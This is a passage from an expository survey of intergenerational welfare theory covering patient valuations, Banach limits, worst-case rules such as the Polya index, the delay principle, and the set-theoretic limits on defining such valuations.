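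The second class is also guaranteed to rank x strictly above y when x is better by a fixed amount from some date on, although this guarantee was supposed to be the other difference between the classes. Suppose the amount is 0.1. If we lower x by 0.05 at every date, its total is still higher than y's at all late dates, so the lowered stream is at least as good as y. By uniform Pareto, x is strictly better than the lowered stream and hence than y. Nakamura's two lists therefore differ only in how they justify the same rules.

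### Discount factors close to 1

Long-run averages also have a close connection to discounting. Both Nakamura and Jonsson and Voorneveld use the fact that a discounted value is itself a weighted average of running averages:

(1 − d)·(x₀ + d·x₁ + d²·x₂ + …) = (1 − d)²·(μ₁ + 2d·μ₂ + 3d²·μ₃ + …)

The weights on the right add up to one. With d = 0.99, they are highest for the averages over the first 99 and the first 100 dates. As d approaches 1, the weight on each fixed horizon tends to zero, so nearly all the weight moves to longer horizons. The lower and upper limits of the discounted values therefore lie between those of the running averages. In particular, if the running averages converge, the discounted values converge to the same number, as Georg Frobenius proved in 1880.

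For bounded streams the converse also holds, by a theorem of G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood, so the running averages converge exactly when the discounted values converge as d tends to 1. Jovan Karamata's later proof starts from the fact that if the discounted values converge as d approaches 1, so do those for d², d³ and so on, because these factors also approach 1. The proof combines discounted sums that use these factors, some with negative coefficients, to closely approximate equal weights on the first T dates and zero weight afterwards. For a bounded stream, the remaining error has little effect on the value.

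If a stream is unbounded, its discounted value can converge even though its running averages do not. For example, the stream (1, −2, 3, −4, …) has the discounted value (1 − d)/(1 + d)², which tends to 0 as d approaches 1, but its running averages approach ½ at odd horizons and −½ at even ones.

The theorem implies that, for any stream with a long-run average, discounting very little gives nearly the same value as a patient valuation, though how close d must be to 1 depends on the stream. For other bounded streams, the limits of discounted values may cover only part of the range. For the doubling stream, these limits stay close to ½, so letting d approach 1 can never produce the patient valuation that gives it ⅓.

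Multiplying by 1 − d also makes any difference in total value that does not grow with the horizon shrink to zero as d tends to 1. Jonsson and Voorneveld therefore compare discounted totals without this factor. The total for (1, 0, 1, 0, …) then exceeds that of its shift (0, 1, 0, 1, …) by 1/(1 + d), which tends to ½, so the first stream is strictly better. Patient valuations, which keep the factor, give both streams the same value.

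### Separability instead of addition

Nakamura's axioms involve adding welfare numbers, so they take those numbers as given. Two other approaches start with streams of outcomes, such as standards of living, and derive the numbers from the ranking of those streams. *A characterization of Cesàro average utility* (Pivato 2022) and *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams* (Li and Wakker 2024) both rely on *separability*, the principle that generations with the same outcome in two streams do not affect how the streams compare.

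Pivato assumes that outcomes form a connected space, with no gaps between them, and characterises the rankings that compare streams by the long-run average of a continuous utility function. Li and Wakker need neither assumption. They impose four conditions on repeating streams:

- the ranking is complete and transitive;
- rearranging the outcomes within the repeating block makes no difference;
- if two blocks of equal length begin with the same outcome, replacing it with another in both does not change their ranking;
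- if one block is better than another of the same length, repeating it often enough outweighs any fixed disadvantage elsewhere in the cycle.

These conditions hold exactly when some utility function ranks repeating streams by their average utility.

Endlessly repeated blocks of generations can be used to measure utility, in place of the usual continuity assumption. Suppose there are only three outcomes, poverty, comfort and wealth, and set the utility of poverty at 0 and that of wealth at 1. If constant comfort is exactly as good as endlessly repeating two wealthy generations and one poor one, the utility of comfort is ⅔. If no repeated block is exactly as good as constant comfort, comparisons with longer blocks can narrow the utility down to any desired precision. A finite number of generations would not offer enough different proportions for this.

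Nakamura's axioms also settle a moral question that separability leaves open, which is whether an equal stream is better than an unequal one with the same average. His axioms make (3, 1, 3, 1, …) as good as (2, 2, 2, 2, …), because both average 2. If these numbers measure living standards, Li and Wakker's conditions allow each number's utility to be its square root. The unequal stream then has an average utility of about 1.37 and the equal one about 1.41, so the equal stream is better. Nakamura can reply that his numbers already include any extra concern for the worse off. But someone who thinks the importance of a generation's gain depends on how well other generations fare will reject both separability and additivity.

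Li and Wakker's result covers only *stable* streams. Repeating a stream's first n outcomes forever gives a repeating stream for each n. The original stream is stable if, for any two repeating streams B and W with B better than W, these repetitions are eventually all no better than B or eventually all no worse than W. With poverty and wealth in place of 0 and 1, the doubling stream's running averages keep moving from below 0.4 to above 0.6. It therefore fails the condition when W and B have averages 0.4 and 0.6. Their theorem gives the doubling stream no value, whereas a patient valuation gives it one that the axioms do not determine.

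## Principles that lead to these weights, and rules that use many of them at once

The axioms behind patient valuations allow the doubling stream any value between ⅓ and ⅔. A decision-maker can use many valuations instead of picking one, and rank each stream by the lowest value that any of them gives it. Economists have derived such rules, weights included, from conditions on preferences that refer only to which streams are at least as good as others.

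### From cautious preferences to a set of weights

Marinacci builds on a theorem that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved for choice under uncertainty. In their setting the weights are probabilities, and someone who is unsure of the probabilities judges each option by its lowest expected value. Marinacci puts dates in the place of uncertain events. For streams of welfare, his basic axioms amount to the following:

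- the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and does not make all streams equally good;
- a stream that is at least as high at every date is at least as good;
- averaging two streams with the same constant stream, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged;
- if two streams are equally good, averaging them date by date gives a stream at least as good as either.

The last axiom, a preference for smoothing, introduces caution. If (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) are equally good, the axiom allows their average, a constant ½, to be strictly better than both, which is impossible under a linear valuation.

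By the theorem, a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a closed and convex set C of discount structures such that the ranking compares streams by

I(x) = min V_μ(x), over all μ in C

where V_μ(x) is the value of x under the weights μ. Suppose C contains an ultrafilter weight that makes the even dates large, another that makes the odd dates large, and all mixtures of the two. Then each alternating stream is worth 0 and the constant stream is worth ½. The minimum comes from the smoothing axiom, which makes I a concave function. A concave function lies below all its tangents and touches one at every point, so its value is that of the lowest tangent. The other axioms ensure that these tangents are discount structures.

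Marinacci gives two reasons for consulting many weights. First, the ideal weight of a set of dates would be its *natural density*, the limit of its share of the first T dates as T grows. Many sets have no natural density, so an agent might use every discount structure that agrees with it where it exists. Second, the agent may be unsure which weights to use. This reason is weaker for dates than for events. With events, one probability may turn out to fit the facts better than another, so pessimism guards against a real danger. No fact shows that one Banach limit is right and another wrong, so it is less clear what using the lowest value guards against. Marinacci notes that reversing the smoothing axiom leads to the corresponding rules that use the highest values.

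Under full additivity, smoothing is never a strict improvement, and C contains only one discount structure. Dong-Xuan and Bich credit the two additive rules to Yann Rébillé's *Patience in some non-additive models*. Finite anonymity makes the single discount structure purely finitely additive, and indifference between every stream and its shift makes it a Banach limit. Without additivity, finite anonymity rules out less, because it also allows the greatest-lower-bound rule, which uses weights concentrated on single dates.

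### Two strengths of time invariance

*Time invariance* requires every stream to be as good as its shift. Since the shift drops the first entry, changing welfare at date 0 can make no difference to a stream's value. But if some weights in C determine the value of a stream and give date 0 a positive weight, lowering welfare at date 0 lowers that value. So weights that determine a stream's value must give date 0 no weight, and repeated shifts extend the argument to every later date. Any weights in C that never determine a value also turn out to give single dates no weight, so C contains only purely finitely additive weights.

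These weights need not be Banach limits. For example, the rule that values each stream at its lower limit satisfies time invariance, even though its set of weights includes all ultrafilter weights. A shift may change the value that each of these weights gives a stream, but time invariance only requires that the lowest value stay the same.

Marinacci therefore introduces a stronger axiom, *time invariance independence*. It concerns a stream with a 1 on some set of dates A and a 0 elsewhere, and a second stream with the 0s and 1s swapped. Their average is a constant ½. The axiom requires the average to keep this value if only the first stream is shifted before averaging. When A is the set of even dates, the shifted first stream and the second stream are both (0, 1, 0, 1, …). Their average is the same stream, so it must be worth ½. The lower limit gives it 0 and so violates the axiom.

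If any weights in C gave the first stream a lower value after the shift than before, they would give the new average a value below ½, and so would the rule. Therefore, no weights in C lower the value of such a stream when it shifts. Exchanging the roles of the two streams shows that none raise it either, so every member of C is a Banach limit.

Marinacci then takes C to be the set of all Banach limits, because he sees no prior reason to exclude any. By Sucheston's formula, the value of a stream is then its lowest limiting window average, the limit of its lowest averages over ever longer windows. Marinacci calls the ranking with the largest possible set *canonical*. The other axioms don't force this choice, since a single Banach limit satisfies them all, and so does the lowest value over any closed and convex set of Banach limits. They determine only the values of almost convergent streams.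 The largest set gives the most cautious ranking the axioms permit, and a lack of reasons for excluding particular weights is a weak argument for that much caution.

### Rearrangements and the Polya index

A rule that takes the lowest value over a set of discount structures can be indifferent to all rearrangements of a stream, although no single discount structure is. Marinacci proves that only one rule satisfies this indifference, called "naive patience", together with time invariance and the basic axioms. That rule values each stream at its lower limit.

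The reason lies in the sets of dates that are infinite and leave out infinitely many dates. A rearrangement can turn any such set into any other, so the streams with a 1 on one of these sets and a 0 elsewhere all have the same value v. Each set can be split into two infinite parts, whose streams also have value v. The lowest value of a sum is at least the sum of the lowest values, so v is at least 2v, which makes v zero. So for each of these sets, some weights in C give it no weight and put everything on the remaining dates.

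Let ℓ be the lower limit of a stream x. For any small margin, x is at most ℓ plus that margin at infinitely many dates. Some weights in C are concentrated entirely on those dates, so they give x a value of at most ℓ plus the margin. No purely finitely additive weights give x a value below ℓ, so the rule must give it exactly ℓ. This result requires time invariance, because the greatest lower bound of a stream also does not depend on the order of its entries.

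A rule that ignores frequency so completely treats a future in which one date in every million is bad, forever, as no better than one in which every date is that bad. Marinacci prefers a weaker axiom, *cardinal patience*. It applies to streams in which, for every level of welfare, the set of dates with at least that welfare has a natural density. It requires indifference only to rearrangements that preserve these densities.

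The stream with rare gaps shows what this adds to time invariance. Moving its zeros to the dates 1, 2, 4, 8, … preserves their density and gives a stream that every Banach limit values at 1, so the original must now be worth 1 too. In general, the weights in C must agree with natural density wherever it exists. Marinacci adds a technical condition that extends this agreement from sets of dates to all streams with a long-run average. The largest set of weights that meets these requirements gives the *Polya index*:

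P(x) = lim_ε→0 [ lim inf_T→∞ (the average of x over the dates from (1 − ε)T to T) ]

The name refers to George Pólya, who introduced the corresponding densities of sets in 1929. With ε = 0.01, the average covers the last 1% of the dates before T, or about 10,000 dates when T is a million. These windows grow in proportion to T, so gaps that take up a vanishing share of the dates cannot fill them. But they leave out most of the past, unlike the running averages. (Marinacci's theorem also lists naive patience among the axioms, evidently by mistake. The Polya index falls from ½ to ¼ when gains move from every second date to every fourth.)

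Marinacci gives a second description of the index that is often easier to use. The Polya index of x is the least upper bound of the long-run averages of all streams that have such an average and are nowhere higher than x. Suppose y is one of these streams when x is the doubling stream. Each bad stretch of the doubling stream runs from some date T to date 2T, so y is never positive there and its cumulative total cannot grow. The average of y over the first 2T dates is therefore at most half its average over the first T. Its long-run average L must then satisfy L ≤ L/2, so L cannot be positive. The stream of zeros is also nowhere higher than the doubling stream and has an average of 0, so the Polya index of the doubling stream is 0.

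### Improvements that come one date later

Dong-Xuan and Bich start from disagreement about discount rates. They cite a 2001 survey by Martin Weitzman in which economists recommended an average rate of 3.96% for long-term projects, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. Their central axiom, the *delay principle*, says that delaying an improvement may make it smaller but must not turn it into a harm. Formally, let x be the status quo and let g be the stream of gains and losses that a project adds to it. If x + g is at least as good as x, then x + (0, g), in which g starts one date later, is also at least as good as x.

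For a linear valuation V, the status quo drops out, and the principle says that V(0, g) is not negative if V(g) is not negative. Subtracting the constant V(g) from every entry of g gives a stream worth exactly 0. Neither this stream nor its negative is a loss, so neither may become a loss when delayed, and the delayed stream must also be worth 0. By linearity,

V(0, g) = k·V(g), where k = V(0, 1, 1, 1, …)

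Applying this to a gain of 1 at date t gives p(t + 1) = k·p(t), where p(t) is the weight of date t. Since k is the weight of all dates after date 0, it lies between 0 and 1, and p(0) = 1 − k.

If k is less than 1, the weights are (1 − k), (1 − k)k, (1 − k)k² and so on, which is exponential discounting with d = k. The dates from n on have total weight kⁿ, which tends to zero, so no weight is left for the remote future. If k is 1, the equation for single dates implies only that they all have the same weight, which must be zero. Ultrafilter weights also meet this condition. But the full equation becomes V(0, g) = V(g) for every stream g, and only Banach limits satisfy it.

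Dong-Xuan and Bich use a fixed-point theorem to extend this result to cautious rankings. They keep monotonicity, continuity and a form of the smoothing axiom, and require that adding the same constant to two streams never changes their order. Together with the delay principle, these axioms hold exactly when the ranking compares streams by

I(x) = min [V_μ(x) + c(μ)]

where μ ranges over all exponential weights and all Banach limits. The *cost* c(μ) is zero or positive, possibly infinite, and its lowest value is zero. The higher the cost of some weights, the less often they determine the result, so Dong-Xuan and Bich interpret a low cost as confidence in them.

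Suppose exponential weights with d = 0.99 have a penalty of 0, one Banach limit has a penalty of 0.2, and all other weights have an infinite penalty. A stream with welfare 1 for 100 dates and ½ ever after has a discounted value of 0.817. The Banach limit gives it ½, or 0.7 with the penalty added, so the stream is worth 0.7, the smaller total. If the Banach limit's penalty were 0.4, its total would be 0.9 and the stream would be worth 0.817. But doubling welfare at every date would then raise the discounted value to 1.634 and the Banach limit's total only to 1.4, so the stream would be worth 1.4. The weights that determine a stream's value can therefore depend on the scale of welfare. An axiom requiring that multiplying two streams by the same positive number never changes their order removes this dependence. Every penalty is then either zero or infinite, and the rule is again a plain minimum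 over a set.

One can check directly that all these rules satisfy the delay principle. For any weights μ with the factor k,

V_μ(x + (0, g)) + c(μ) = (1 − k)·[V_μ(x) + c(μ)] + k·[V_μ(x + g) + c(μ)]

The first bracket is at least I(x), and the second is at least I(x + g). If g is an improvement, I(x + g) is at least I(x), so the left side is at least I(x) for every μ.

The further axiom of monotone continuity excludes the Banach limits, which weight all periods equally, because under them a large enough permanent loss outweighs any finite penalty, however late the loss starts. The axiom also forces the penalty on exponential weights to grow without bound as d approaches 1, so a rule that satisfies it heavily penalises weights that are nearly equal.

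Adding time invariance instead excludes exponential discounting. Under time invariance, a stream that loses n at date 0 and is zero afterwards must be as good as the stream of zeros. Exponential weights value this loss at −(1 − d)n, which outweighs any finite penalty when n is large enough. The remaining rules use only Banach limits, and Marinacci's window rule is the case where every Banach limit has zero penalty.

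If a planner must respect every unanimous judgement of the experts she consults, she must also assign infinite cost to every discount factor that none of them recommends. Suppose one expert recommends d = 0.95, another recommends d = 0.99, and the planner compromises on 0.97. Dong-Xuan and Bich show how to construct a stream that is worth 1,000·(d − 0.97)² under every discount factor d. The stream is (940.9, −999.1, 0.9, 0.9, …). Both experts value it at 0.4 and prefer it to a constant 0.2, but a planner who used only 0.97 would value it at 0 and prefer the constant stream.

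In another theorem, Dong-Xuan and Bich replace the delay principle with the condition that an improvement is still an improvement after its gains and losses are rearranged among finitely many dates. For a linear valuation, this makes all dates count equally. If date s had more weight than date t, a gain of 1 at s with a loss of 1 at t would be an improvement, and swapping them would make it a harm. Given the axiom about scale, the rules that satisfy the condition are exactly the minimums over closed, convex sets of purely finitely additive weights. No rule satisfies the condition for all rearrangements. The lower limit fails it, although it satisfies naive patience. Starting from x = (0, 1, 0, 1, …), adding the project g = (1, −1, 1, −1, …) leaves the lower limit at 0. If each 1 in g is swapped with the −1 after it, adding the rearranged project to x gives (−1, 2, −1, 2, …), whose lower limit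 is −1.

The lower limit also violates the delay principle, as the same project shows. Starting g one date later gives (0, 2, −1, 2, −1, …), whose lower limit is also −1. A rule can therefore be indifferent to shifting the whole stream and still not count a delayed improvement as an improvement.

### Should a delay be harmless?

Dong-Xuan and Bich motivate their principle by saying that a profitable policy stays profitable if its implementation is delayed by one period. The formal axiom covers only the case where exactly the same gains and losses occur one period later. Real delays usually change what a project achieves. For example, a flood barrier finished a year after a flood can't prevent the damage from that flood. The axiom therefore doesn't show that postponing a policy is safe, and evidence that a delay would be harmful doesn't count against the axiom.

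Even an exact delay is not always a loss. *Comparative Patience* (2024) calls one sequence superior to another if everyone who discounts the future prefers it. Over the first T dates, the total of g exceeds that of its delayed version, (0, g), by the entry of g at date T − 1. So if no entry is negative, anyone whose weights never increase with time values g at least as highly as (0, g). If some entries are negative, some such people will prefer the delay. The delay principle does not cover these preferences, since it applies only to comparisons between the delayed project and doing nothing.

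The principle presupposes that the future has no fixed end. Suppose only three dates count, with equal weights. An investment with effects (−1, −1, 3) is then an improvement. If it starts one date later, its costs still fall within the three dates but its return does not, so it is no longer an improvement. A known last date would therefore be a good reason to reject the principle, though it would also remove the need for infinite streams.

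A more troubling case involves inequality. Let the status quo be (0, 2, 0, 2, …) and let a project add (1, −1, 1, −1, …). The result is (1, 1, 1, 1, …), which an egalitarian would welcome. If the project starts one date later, the result is (0, 3, −1, 3, −1, …), where the well-off gain at the expense of the badly off. The delay principle requires this to be at least as good as the status quo. Its defenders can say that the numbers already include whatever extra importance the badly off deserve, but then it is hard to see why the ranking should also include a preference for smoothing. With time invariance, that preference has no effect on repeating streams, because all Banach limits agree on the value of each one.

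The principle also excludes a natural way to value both the present and the remote future. Suppose half the weight follows exponential discounting with d = ½ and the other half follows a Banach limit. A project that brings a gain of 3 now and a loss of 1 at every later date has a discounted value of 1 and a Banach limit of −1, so its total value is 0 and it counts as acceptable. If it starts one date later, the discounted value falls to ½ and the Banach limit stays at −1. The total is then −¼, so the project is no longer acceptable. Someone who cares especially about the present has an understandable reason for this change of mind, since the gain now comes later and the permanent loss is as large as before.

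The best argument against such reversals is Ramsey's point about consistency. If the next generation used the same weights, counted from its own date, it would accept the project that the present generation rejects on its behalf. But Dong-Xuan and Bich acknowledge that their own rule is time-inconsistent, so they cannot rely on this argument. The delay principle seems plausible to someone who already thinks that a single discount factor, or none, should apply to all dates, but it gives little reason to hold that view.

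### Four worst-case rules compared

The values below show how much the choice of weights matters for a cautious rule. The alternating stream is (1, 0, 1, 0, …).

| Rule | Weights consulted | Alternating stream | Stream with rare gaps | Doubling stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | All purely finitely additive weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest limiting window average | All Banach limits | ½ | 0 | 0 |
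| Polya index | Banach limits that agree with every long-run average | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Lower limit of the running averages | Patient valuations | ½ | 1 | ⅓ |

Each set of weights contains the one below it, so moving down the table removes weights, which can raise the lowest value but never lower it. Requiring shift-invariance raises the value of the alternating stream, because it excludes ultrafilters that put all the weight on the stream's bad dates. Requiring agreement with long-run averages raises the value of the stream with rare gaps, because the weights can no longer concentrate on the gaps. The last three rules are minimums over closed sets of Banach limits, so they all satisfy the delay principle.

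The last two sets are easy to confuse. According to *Range of density measures* (Sleziak and Ziman, 2013), Lauwers claimed in a short note that all weights agreeing with natural density are mixtures of limits of running averages along ultrafilters. If so, they could only give the doubling stream values from ⅓ to ⅔. Sleziak and Ziman refute the claim with averages that give later dates more weight. If the weights on the first T dates are proportional to the date, the weighted averages agree with the long-run average wherever it exists, but for the doubling stream they swing between ⅕ and ⅘. With weights proportional to the square of the date, they swing between 1/9 and 8/9, and higher powers widen the range towards 0 and 1.

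A similar example shows that Lauwers's condition on rearrangements does not characterise patient valuations, although Neyman and Nakamura both credit him with a theorem that it does. The valuation in this example averages the welfare at dates T/2 to T and takes the limit along an ultrafilter that contains the set of horizons {2, 8, 32, …}. A rearrangement π with π(t)/t tending to 1 moves only a vanishing share of entries into or out of these windows, so it leaves the value of a stream unchanged. At those horizons the windows coincide with the good stretches of the doubling stream, so that stream has value 1. Patient valuations satisfy Lauwers's condition, but so do valuations like this one, which favour later dates.

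Marinacci could not identify an axiom that leads from the Polya index to the lower limit of the running averages. The cumulative-total principle, which Neyman later used for single valuations, can serve as that axiom. Under this principle, if the cumulative total of a stream h is never negative, adding h to any stream cannot make that stream worse. If some weights in C valued h negatively, so would some weights that determine the value of a stream y, and adding h to y would lower y's value. All weights in C must therefore respect the principle, and with time invariance they must be patient valuations. The largest such set gives the lower limit of the running averages.

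This is a good reason to prefer that rule to the Polya index. The index ranks the doubling stream below a constant stream of 0.1, even though the doubling stream's cumulative total is higher from the second date on and its lead grows without limit.

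## No formula: the axiom of choice, measurability and disagreement between Banach limits

The lower limit of the running averages has a simple formula, but none of the patient valuations behind it does, and neither does any other purely finitely additive valuation. Each construction so far has included a step that guarantees existence without producing an example, and set theorists have shown that such a step is unavoidable. The constructions alone don't show this, as Lauwers (2010) points out in *Purely finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects*. Mathematicians first proved Brouwer's fixed-point theorem without being able to locate the fixed point, and later found algorithms for locating it.

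### How much choice the weights need

According to the *axiom of choice*, for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function that picks one member from each. The axiom is needed only when there are infinitely many sets and no rule, such as "take the smallest number", for picking the members. Logicians write ZF for the standard Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory, and ZFC for those axioms plus the axiom of choice.

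*Dependent choice*, a weaker axiom than the axiom of choice, allows an endless sequence of choices in which each may depend on the one before. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, writes that it is enough for classical analysis and almost all of formal economics. The Hahn–Banach theorem does not follow from dependent choice, but it is weaker than the full axiom of choice. *Cutting a Cake Is Not Always a 'Piece of Cake'* (2021) describes the theorem as essentially equivalent to the principle that additive weights on some sets can be extended to all sets.

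To show that axioms cannot prove a statement, logicians build a *model*, a mathematical universe in which the axioms are true and the statement is false. Hyperbolic geometry shows in this way that Euclid's other axioms do not imply the parallel postulate. In 1970 Robert Solovay built a model of ZF with dependent choice. Pincus and Solovay (1977) report in *Definability of measures and ultrafilters* that this model contains no purely finitely additive weights on the dates. Solovay assumed an inaccessible cardinal, an infinity so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists, but David Pincus found another model without these weights that does not require that assumption.

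Lauwers gives a short proof that the weights cannot exist in Solovay's model. Suppose μ gives every date weight zero. For an infinite set A of dates n₀ < n₁ < n₂ < …, count the dates from n₀ until just before n₁, skip those from n₁ until just before n₂, and keep alternating in this way. If A consists of the powers of 2, the counted dates are the good dates of the doubling stream. Call A heavy if its counted dates have total weight more than ½.

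Removing n₀ from A exchanges the counted and skipped stretches, apart from finitely many dates. If A is heavy, the smaller set is not, and if the counted dates of A weigh less than ½, the smaller set is heavy. If they weigh exactly ½, a different subset is needed. Keeping only n₀, n₃, n₄, n₇, n₈, … adds every second skipped stretch to the count, and keeping only n₀, n₁, n₂, n₅, n₆, n₉, … adds the others. Since the skipped stretches weigh ½ in total, the counted dates of one of these two subsets weigh at least ¾, so that subset is heavy.

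Every infinite set of dates therefore contains an infinite subset of the opposite kind. A division of the infinite sets of dates into two kinds is called *non-Ramsey* if it has this property. Adrian Mathias proved that Solovay's model contains no non-Ramsey division, so it contains no such μ.

The full axiom of choice implies that purely finitely additive weights on the dates exist, but not that any formula defines them. Pincus and Solovay report a model of ZFC in which no formula does, even if it may refer to any real number. The digits of a real number can encode an infinite list of stipulations, so in that model even such a list would not single out one set of weights. In Kurt Gödel's constructible universe, however, all sets have a definable order, so "the first non-principal ultrafilter in that order" defines a set of weights. Some formulas might therefore define such weights, but ZFC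 cannot prove that any particular formula does.

These results answer a question that Nakamura leaves for future work: whether the linear rankings in his Theorems 4 and 5 require the axiom of choice. The valuations behind those rankings are patient, so they give every date weight zero, and ZF with dependent choice cannot prove that any exist. The rankings therefore require more than dependent choice but less than the full axiom, because the Hahn–Banach theorem is enough.

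In fact, patient valuations need no more choice than any other purely finitely additive weights. Given such weights φ, one can value each stream x at

V(x) = φ(μ₁(x), μ₂(x), μ₃(x), …)

which is the integral of its running averages against φ. This valuation is linear and lies between the lower and upper limits of the running averages, so it is patient, and the step from φ to V involves no choice.

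The difficulty arises only with full additivity. Nakamura gives four explicit rules that satisfy all the axioms in his two lists that use weaker additivity conditions. These rules include the lower and upper limits of the discounted values as d approaches 1.

### A coin toss for every date

The lack of a formula also affects what we can say about uncertain futures. Suppose a separate toss of a fair coin decides whether welfare at each date is 0 or 1. A valuation V is *measurable* for this experiment if, for every number c, the probability that the stream's value exceeds c is defined. Discounted sums and the lower and upper limits of running averages are all measurable.

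Suppose V is purely finitely additive and measurable. Changing finitely many tosses never changes the value, so it never changes whether the value exceeds a given number c. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, the probability that the value exceeds c is then 0 or 1. This holds for every c, so V takes a single value v with probability 1. Exchanging heads and tails turns a stream worth v into one worth 1 − v. Because the coin is fair, the exchanged stream has the same distribution as the original, so v = 1 − v = ½.

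An ultrafilter weight values every stream of zeros and ones at 0 or 1, never at ½, so it cannot be measurable. Wacław Sierpiński proved the sharper result that the set of streams worth 1 has *inner measure* 0 and *outer measure* 1, meaning that it contains no event of positive probability and that no event of probability below 1 contains it. Someone who values streams this way therefore cannot narrow the probability that the coin produces a good future to less than the whole range from 0 to 1. Fremlin (2010), in *Measure-centering ultrafilters*, describes Sierpiński's result as probably the first of its kind.

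Patient valuations pass this test, since with probability 1 they all value the stream at ½. But Brendle and Larson (2018) show in *Ultrafilter limits of asymptotic density are not universally measurable* that every patient valuation built from running averages along an ultrafilter fails in some other experiment.

They divide the dates into blocks that start at 1, 5, 25, 125 and so on, each four times as long as everything before it. Either the even-numbered blocks or the odd-numbered ones together form a large set of horizons. They pair each block in the large set with the block before it, and let one coin toss decide welfare at every date in the pair. At any horizon in the second block of a pair, at least four fifths of the dates so far belong to that pair, so the running average is either at least ⅘ or at most ⅕. Since these horizons form a large set, the same holds for the stream's value.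 But if the valuation were measurable, the earlier argument would contradict this by making the value ½ with probability 1, because the coin is fair and each toss affects only finitely many dates.

### Medial limits

A *medial limit* avoids this problem. *Robust expected utility maximization with medial limits* (2017) defines it as a linear, monotone valuation that lies between a sequence's lower and upper limits and is measurable whatever the probabilities. The expected value of a random sequence must also equal the value of the sequence of its expected entries. *Superreplication under Model Uncertainty in Discrete Time* (2013) describes medial limits as a kind of Banach limit, but *The Filter Dichotomy and medial limits* (Larson, 2010) does not require shift invariance. Applying a medial limit to a stream's running averages adds shift invariance, giving a patient valuation that is still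 measurable.

Whether medial limits exist depends on axioms beyond ZFC. Jens Christensen and Gabriel Mokobodzki independently derived their existence from the continuum hypothesis, which rules out any infinite size between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Dag Normann later needed only Martin's axiom, which can hold when the continuum hypothesis fails. A still weaker assumption, about how many topologically small sets it takes to cover the real line, is also enough, and *Universally measurable sets in generic extensions* (2010) notes that medial limits exist in many models. But Larson proved that if ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC plus the statement that there are no medial limits. If there are none, every purely finitely additive weight, including every Banach limit, is non-measurable for some experiment.

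This has not stopped researchers in mathematical finance. *Superreplication under Model Uncertainty in Discrete Time* endorses older advice to "adopt the Continuum Hypothesis with the same standing as the Axiom of Choice". *Measurable Hall's theorem for actions of abelian groups* (2019) uses a medial limit to prove a theorem about simply describable sets, but then shows that the theorem's truth does not depend on the continuum hypothesis, so the hypothesis can be dropped. A planner who ranks streams by a medial limit cannot drop it this way, because the medial limit is the ranking. The hypothesis also would not determine which ranking she should use, since if there is one medial limit, there are many.

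### Complete rankings that reward gains

Zame and Lauwers also proved that certain rankings have no explicit description, even when the rankings are not assumed to be linear. Zame considers complete and transitive rankings of streams with welfare between 0 and 1. Any such ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and weak Pareto is non-measurable. ZF with dependent choice cannot prove that such a ranking exists, and ZFC cannot prove that any particular definable ranking meets these conditions. For streams of zeros and ones, Zame assumes strong Pareto instead of weak Pareto.

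The proof is simplest in that second case. Suppose two streams are generated by separate series of fair coin tosses. If the ranking were measurable, a zero–one law for events that are unaffected by finite rearrangements would make the probability that the first stream is better either 0 or 1. The second stream is equally likely to be better, and both probabilities cannot be 1, so both are 0. Almost all streams would therefore be equally good. By strong Pareto, reversing the first toss of a stream makes it strictly better or strictly worse. But reversing a fair toss leaves all probabilities unchanged, so the new stream would almost always be as good as the old one, which is a contradiction.

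A complete ranking can satisfy finite anonymity and strong Pareto and strictly rank almost all pairs of streams. Greinecker and Nielsen describe one in a correction to Zame's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, where Zame had also claimed that any ranking satisfying finite anonymity, measurable or not, has no strict preference between the streams in almost all pairs. Zame wrongly assumed that if two sets each have inner measure 0, so does their union. This is true of measurable sets, and Zame's other theorems need it only for those.

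In a separate 2010 paper, summarised in his later survey, Lauwers considers only streams of zeros and ones. A complete ranking of these streams would again produce a non-Ramsey division if it satisfied finite anonymity and counted it as an improvement when infinitely many generations gain and none lose.

These theorems do not apply to Banach limits, which violate all the Pareto principles they assume, as the next section shows. The argument about weights requires linearity but none of these principles. In *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) and *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2021), Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti study how strong a Pareto principle can be while still allowing an explicit ranking. The table combines their findings with the results above. Every row assumes completeness and finite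 anonymity, and the rows about gains also assume that no one loses.

| Further requirement | Welfare levels | Explicit ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| An improvement if anyone gains | Two or more | No |
| An improvement if infinitely many gain | Two or more | No |
| An improvement if the share of gainers does not tend to zero | Two or more | No |
| An improvement if the share of gainers stays above some positive number | Finitely many | Yes |
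| An improvement if everyone gains | All from 0 to 1 | No |
| An improvement if everyone gains by a fixed amount | All from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| A linear, monotone and normalised valuation | Any bounded | No |

The lower limit of the running averages gives an explicit ranking for both rows marked "Yes". In the first row, welfare has only finitely many levels, so each gain has at least some minimum size. If the share of gainers stays above a positive number, all late running averages rise by at least a fixed amount. Patient valuations satisfy the same requirement for the same reason. They lack a formula because they are linear, not because they are sensitive to gains.

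### Two planners, one set of axioms

Lauwers gives an example in which welfare is 1 at dates whose number begins with the digit 1, and 0 at all others. Of the first 999 dates, 111 are good, and of the first 1,999, 1,111 are. The running average keeps swinging between limits of 1/9 and 5/9. One planner takes the limit of running averages along an ultrafilter that contains the set of horizons 10, 100, 1,000, …, and another uses one that contains the set 20, 200, 2,000, …. The first values the stream at 1/9 and the second at 5/9, so they disagree about whether it is better than a constant ⅓. They accept the same axioms and expect the same future, so no evidence could settle the dispute. Neither could fully explain to the other which valuation she is using.

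Lauwers had already questioned the practical relevance of such weights in *The uniform distributions puzzle* (2009). In the survey he argues that evaluating long-term policies is a normative matter, so only "constructible and well defined criteria" belong in the discussion. His argument seems right for choosing a ranking, but it does not count against using Banach limits in proofs.

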